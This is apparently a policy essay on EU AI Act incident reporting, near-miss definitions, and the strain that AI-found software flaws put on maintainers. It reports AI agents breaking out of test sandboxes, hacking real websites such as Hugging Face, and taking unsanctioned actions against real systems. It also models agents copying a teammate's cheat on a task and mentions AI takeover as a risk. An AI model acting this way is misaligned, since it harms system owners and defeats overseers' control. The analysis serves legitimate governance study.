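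On October 9 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, called a meeting of the Commission's scientific experts and raised the summer's incidents. The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek. The Commission received the replies on November 24. At least one incident seems to have had a European victim, since Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May.

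On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

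Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission could get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports this approach, because its signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The Commission would then need to show only that the hack exposed earlier neglect, not that it was a serious incident. OpenAI could reply that the hack happened in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2. The duties already applied in July, but nobody has tested whether the Commission can fine a company for breaching them before it had those powers.

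### Incidents, hazards and near harms

The OECD's definition of an AI incident closely resembles the Act's. It lists injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. But it doesn't require the harm to be serious or the disruption irreversible, and it includes labour and intellectual property rights. The OECD has a separate category, the AI hazard, for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and "near harm" together.

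Applied to three events from 2026, the definitions give roughly these results.

| Event | AI Act | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| In June, OpenAI's agents use a shared service to reach machines outside their sandboxes | Not a serious incident | Hazard | Probably a near harm |
| In July, the agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed | Incident, if the repairs count as harm to property | Harm |
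| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website | Not a serious incident | Hazard at most | Debatable |

The OECD's split between incidents and hazards lets an organisation record hazards without treating each one as an accident. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission wants reporting under Article 73 to align with the OECD's incident monitor. The monitor now also tracks hazards, but the Act has no equivalent category.

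The two public collections rely mainly on news coverage and voluntary reports. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It can include a failure inside a company only if somebody makes the failure public.

### Which countries cover near misses

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, compared 24 countries on their preparations for AI risks as of August 31. Sixteen had "relatively stable arrangements" for detecting and monitoring signs of risk, but only six had them for incident reporting and near-miss sharing. At least ten governments were therefore watching for AI risks without a similarly stable system for receiving reports of failures.

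The count of six countries overstates how many cover near misses. A country qualifies if it has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling an actual incident, none of which has to involve a near miss. It can earn the top grade without covering near misses if officials have responded to an incident listed in a public database. The assessors counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy, so they are not independent examples.

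China was one of the 24. The report lists Chinese rules on generative AI services, human-like chatbots, agents and the labelling of AI-made content. But the grades for incident reporting don't show whether any country's rules, including China's, cover near misses. The organisation has a strong Chinese membership, and most of the people who wrote the report work at Chinese institutions.

A second comparison, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), leaves out China and the United States and examines the EU and 19 other places that host no developer of the most advanced models. Eleven of the twenty have some provision, binding or not, in each of the four areas studied, from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only five have more than one in every area. Where reporting duties exist, they often come from older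 laws and apply to companies that use AI, not to those that build the models. Like earlier work on the AI Act and California's law, the study found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

### Should the EU require near-miss reports?

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice introducing the draft guidance states that Article 73 "aims to detect risks early". That aim is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires a death or serious harm. The Code's signatories already accept part of the argument for earlier reports. They agree to keep records beforehand because they recognise that information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and that companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they notice the incident. Passing on some of those records would take much less work than creating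 them.

Other developers would benefit too. If the AI Office had received a report when OpenAI's staff first noticed agents on the internet in May, it could have warned Anthropic, Meta and Google, whose models also hacked real systems in tests, to check their test environments. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, partly because safety researchers in other fields do.

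The main practical objection is that there would be too many reports. Almost any successful jailbreak on a weapons topic could have led to a serious incident. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. At that rate, a developer with hundreds of runs a year would file hundreds of reports. The people who led the drafting of the Code wrote in 2025 that the AI Office had excellent but few staff, who were already busy with urgent deadlines. The drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

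Fear of punishment is a harder problem, because the AI Office both receives the reports and investigates the companies that send them. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't clearly prevent the Commission from using its contents as evidence. Anthropic itself disclosed its hacks and now faces a likely investigation alongside OpenAI. Other companies that see this have a reason to record fewer near misses or describe them more mildly. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to separate the Act's incident reports from liability and create independent investigators, as aviation does.

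The EU's own aviation rules, in Regulation 376/2014, combine mandatory and voluntary reports, protect the people who file them and require authorities to remove identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for Article 73. The comparison is limited because aviation rules mainly protect individuals, such as a pilot who admits a mistake, while an AI developer reports as a company. Immunity would be hard to justify for a company whose near misses showed that it had neglected its safeguards. Legislators could more easily protect the employees who report problems.

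The same paper recommends that standardised reports use broad categories instead of written accounts, to protect privacy. Companies might then worry less about exposing trade secrets. But much of the value of a near-miss report is in the written account. The airline pilot who reported a close call with a helicopter near Washington in 2024 also explained that the controller had given no warning, a detail that a form with categories might have left out.

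A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The EU could require a report whenever an agent gets into an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage and the model is not on the market. Other near misses could go to a confidential, voluntary reporting channel run by a body that cannot impose fines. Legislators would first have to narrow the research exemption, which looks unlikely so soon after they postponed most of the Act's high-risk rules.

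## AI-found software flaws: many small burdens on one system

One objection to a European duty to report near misses is that the AI Office would get more reports than it could read. Software maintainers already have that problem. AI systems have become very good at finding flaws in code, and by mid-November 2026 the number of flaws published since January had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. Most of these reports are useful, because people who know about a flaw can fix it before an attacker uses it. But somebody has to read the reports, write the fixes and install them, and the number of people doing that work has not doubled. Cumulative strain is the combined load that many individually tolerable failures place on the people and systems that must absorb them, and the software flaws of 2026 are an unusually well-measured example.

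### A record year

Each published flaw gets a CVE number, a shared public identifier. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, had counted 100,222 for 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another counter, CVE.ICU, showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to searches with AI. Some of it comes from several organisations expanding their cataloguing and filling in old records, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports. The headline's forecast came from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, which had already raised its estimate once. The count passed that forecast months before the end of the year.

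Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month until June, according to a count by Cisco's research unit Talos reported in Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026). In October it fixed more than 1,400 in a single release, more than in all of 2025, and attackers were already using one of them. Companies often have to test each update before installing it, in case it breaks other software. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports experts' warnings that the large batches are straining security teams. After September's batch, Microsoft had to send out an emergency patch to repair what the updates had broken, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026). In a survey by the security company Socura, 22% of British security chiefs said they had called in sick or booked holiday to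 avoid the monthly release.

### What Anthropic's ledger counts

Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. It reports the flaws to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of them. Patrick Garrity, who tracks the ledger for VulnCheck, wrote in its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 flaws were marked as fixed as of November 2. He counted another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

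Those numbers make fixes look rarer than they are. Anthropic (2026) put the number of patched flaws at 629 for the same date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 are the ones that also have the status "fixed" in the ledger. For comparison, a mailing-list message hosted by Openwall (2026), a security project, preserves Anthropic's figures from May.

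| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

Over 23 weeks, the number of unpatched reports tripled as Anthropic sent out roughly 149 reports a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. The share of reports with a patch doubled over the same period, so someone who followed only that rate would have thought the maintainers were catching up.

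Some of the reports describe minor flaws or no flaw at all. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check, partly because some maintainers had asked to receive everything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 such reports, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirming six as low-severity and leaving nine still to assess. False reports add to the strain because maintainers have to read them to find out that they are wrong.

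Maintainers can't see a larger queue of findings that haven't yet been reported to them. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic says this human review limits how fast bugs are reported, and that it has lacked the capacity to report many bugs that it or the firms have already confirmed.

The jump in duplicates, from two in September to 1,670 in November, probably reflects a clean-up of the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity seems to have misread the category when he treats the jump as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. He gives better evidence for that worry in an earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026),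 where he counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

### A backlog with no severe event

Suppose a company's security team receives 100 reports a week about published flaws in the software the company uses, and can deal with 90. It takes them in the order they arrive.

| After | Reports received | Dealt with | Share dealt with | Backlog | Work waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
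| 13 weeks | 1,300 | 1,170 | 90% | 130 | 1.4 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 2,600 | 2,340 | 90% | 260 | 2.9 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 5,200 | 4,680 | 90% | 520 | 5.8 weeks |
| 104 weeks | 10,400 | 9,360 | 90% | 1,040 | 11.6 weeks |

No report in this example is worse than any other, so a rule that judges each event separately will never trigger a review. A rule based on the share of reports dealt with won't either, since that share stays at 90%. But the backlog keeps growing, and by the end of the first year a new report waits about 40 days before anyone looks at it. If the company required a review whenever more than four weeks of work was waiting, the rule would trigger one in the 37th week.

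Unhandled reports can also create more work. Another researcher may find the same flaw, or a customer may ask about it. If every 100 reports in the backlog led to one extra report a week in this way, the backlog after a year would be about 680 instead of 520.

If only one or two of the 100 weekly reports matter, and the team can recognise them, it can fix those the same day and let the rest wait. Severity grades are supposed to identify the urgent reports, but in Anthropic's ledger Claude had graded 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while the maintainers put 51.3% of the same findings at those levels. With Claude's grades, the team would get 91 or 92 urgent reports a week, more than it can handle even if it ignores everything else. With the maintainers' grades, it would get about 51 urgent reports and could keep up with them.

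### How many flaws attackers use

The best argument against alarm is that attackers use few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and calls it stable. FIRST also distinguishes the many published flaws from the few that attackers use, or soon will, and that could do damage. In June it expected people who patch live systems to have a steady workload for the rest of the year, and people who maintain code to have roughly twice as much work.

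In July, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) showed that the share of flaws that were exploited had halved since peaking at 2.7% in late 2023, even though the number of exploited flaws rose.

| | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 in 2025 | 97,664 by November 14 |
| Additions to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws | 884 in 2025 | 1,363 by mid-November |
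| Additions to the US government's list | 224 in 2025 | 324 by November 27 |
| Median time from publication to first known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half |

The 2025 figure in the second row comes from VulnCheck's annual report (2026), and the third row is a count from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). A share can hold steady or fall while the number of cases grows, and VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws had risen by more than half with six weeks of the year left. The record also changed quickly. In late July, Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported no rise on the government's list.

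Another weakness of the share is that nobody has a reliable denominator, as with the crash reports on automated vehicles. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not divide exploited flaws by total CVEs, since the total has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

Some of Garrity's figures support the calmer view. Every half-year, about 200 flaws become known targets within 31 days of publication, and that number has barely changed since 2024. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws he could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, so AI has not been finding an especially dangerous kind of flaw. He warns that the 2026 figures will rise because exploitation often comes to light months or years later.

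Those 200 early targets matter to the team in the example because, by the end of its first year, it takes more than 31 days to reach a new report. Real companies were slow even before the summer. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that the median time to patch had risen from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable (2026). Some products no longer receive fixes, so more time would not help. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller whose manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes in March. VulnCheck recorded the first attempt to exploit one of them an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US database.

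### Thresholds that moved under the load

Several organisations responded to the flood of reports by changing which flaws they treat as urgent. In January curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's payments for reported flaws because AI-written reports were overwhelming the team. Since October 26 curl has handled only high and critical flaws in private. Anyone who finds a less severe flaw must report it publicly, where more people can help judge and fix it. Stenberg says over 90% of reports in recent years fell below the new threshold.

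This is an accepted risk, since attackers can read the public posts too. It differs from NASA's acceptance of O-ring erosion because Stenberg announced the change and explained why, and others can check whether attackers start using curl's minor flaws.

In June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, replaced its fixed repair deadlines for federal agencies with four questions: whether the internet can reach the affected machine, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the whole attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to install the fix and must also check whether someone has already broken in. A flaw with a high severity score may now wait if nobody outside can reach the machine. The questions help agencies decide what to fix first but don't give them more staff, and the one about current attacks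 can only identify a flaw after attackers have used it on someone. In the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23% of VulnCheck's newly listed flaws on or before the day of publication.

Microsoft is testing "risk cohorts", which group flaws by the kind of system they affect so that an administrator can decide about a group at once (Cybernews, *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025's annual total*, 2026).

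### When one failure leads to another

The queue example assumes that reports arrive independently. Failures by AI agents may not be independent, because agents that share their work can learn from one another, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board. An agent that sees a teammate cheat on a task and have the work accepted may try the same thing.

A first cheat that a reviewer would probably call trivial on its own can spread if enough other agents see it. Suppose each cheating agent's work reaches four agents that have not yet cheated, and 40% of them copy it. Each cheat then leads to 1.6 more on average, and cheating spreads until it runs out of new agents. If the work reaches only two agents, each cheat leads to 0.8 more on average, and cheating dies out. The first cheat looks the same in both networks, so a developer has to track how the number of cheats changes and how the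 agents are connected.

### Counting related events as one

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to add up related computer incidents. Gomez and colleagues list some of the thresholds it uses, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours, and costs above €100,000. If a faulty update locks a different 30,000 clients out of a bank's app on each of four days, the combined total of 120,000 passes the client threshold, though no single day does.

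Gomez and colleagues included a similar step in their eight criteria for AI incidents, which they tested on ten cases in a paper assessing the rules as they stood in April 2026. One case was the sexualised images of real people that users made with Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image scored two or three on a five-point severity scale, too low to escalate. Treating the images as one incident changed the result to "escalate". But they report that the combined case still scored no higher than three in any category on the written scale, because the scale has no way to add distress to loss of dignity. So grouping the images seems to have led to escalation only with some help from the assessors' judgement.

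Grouping events by cause would have helped at OpenAI, where the events of May and June involved agents misusing the same package store. It would help much less with the large number of AI-found software flaws. A memory error in Windows and a login bug in a chat program have no common cause, but the same people must deal with both, and a rule that groups events by cause would miss the combined burden on them.

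For harms with no clear beginning or end, Gomez and colleagues propose tracking a rate and escalating when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Their example is OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Developers would first have to agree on categories and then measure continuously, because each company now publishes only occasional figures in its own terms. Like the exploited share, a rate can miss growth in the number of people affected. If the number of users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%, about a million people would be affected without triggering an alarm tied to the rate, so the count would need a threshold too.

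### Measuring spare capacity

Strain could also be measured directly, from the size of the backlog, the age of its oldest reports and how long people take to respond. These measures work whatever causes the load. Dividing the backlog by the number of reports a team can clear in a week gives the weeks of work waiting, and a company or regulator can set a limit on that number.

Average patch time and backlog size can both be misleading. In May, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, serious flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model took about two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out every flaw still waiting and can stay low however many go unpatched. A team can also shrink its backlog by closing reports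 without reading them.

Whoever sends the reports is the obvious person to act on the number. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and Anthropic says it considers how many reports a maintainer already has when contacting them. Sending reports more slowly gives maintainers time but leaves flaws open for longer, and an attacker with a similar model can find them too. Checking reports more thoroughly first may be better. KIberblick runs a small AI search for flaws and tests each finding before sending it. It says maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports, though it is judging its own product and 120 reports is a small load.

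No sender can solve the problem alone, because curl's maintainers receive reports from many people and each sender sees only its own. As with the records of close calls over Washington, different organisations hold the numbers and nobody has the job of adding them up. A shared count for each project, showing how many reports were open and for how long, would let every sender see when a team couldn't take any more.

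### Accumulative risk and the case for adaptation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies this kind of accumulation to society as a whole. Her *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes two ways AI might lead to human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. The decisive kind is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a system that people cannot control. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms, such as security weaknesses and the erosion of economic and political institutions, interact and gradually reduce society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. On this account, the severity of the final shock explains little about the collapse, and a regulator who grades each event by its own damage will miss the gradual loss of society's ability to recover.

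The software flaws partly fit Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms. A growing backlog uses up spare capacity, and a team with six weeks of work waiting would cope worse with a flaw like Log4Shell than a team with none. But the flaws existed before AI found them, so the burden is repair work, and every fix leaves the software safer than it was. Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms bring no such improvement. The figures for 2026 show no sign of a collapse.

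A critic of Kasirzadeh could reply that people notice strain and adapt. Stenberg and CISA changed their rules within months. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code, though it also sells tools for use until then. Companies that find and fix their own flaws now do more of both. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in July, 401 of which it had found itself, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. But adapting is easiest for those with money, and a volunteer who maintains a small library cannot hire people to help.

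The published counts don't yet show which of these views is right. Researchers would have to follow the flaws published in each half-year for two or three years, because exploitation is discovered late, and compare how many were eventually exploited. They would also need to know whether each exploited flaw was already waiting in a maintainer's or security team's queue when the attack came. If most victims were attacked through flaws in those queues, the strain caused the damage. If attackers mostly used flaws that nobody had reported, long queues matter less than they seem to.

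On the adaptation view, time to patch should fall once discoveries level off. If it kept rising, perhaps because worn-out maintainers had quit, that would support Kasirzadeh's claim that many small burdens can do lasting damage to the capacity to respond.

Anthropic's ledger could supply a small part of this evidence, since it dates each finding and Anthropic publishes the details there once the maintainers have had time to respond. Anyone could then check whether a flaw that attackers used had been waiting for a fix. By November 9, Garrity had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them.
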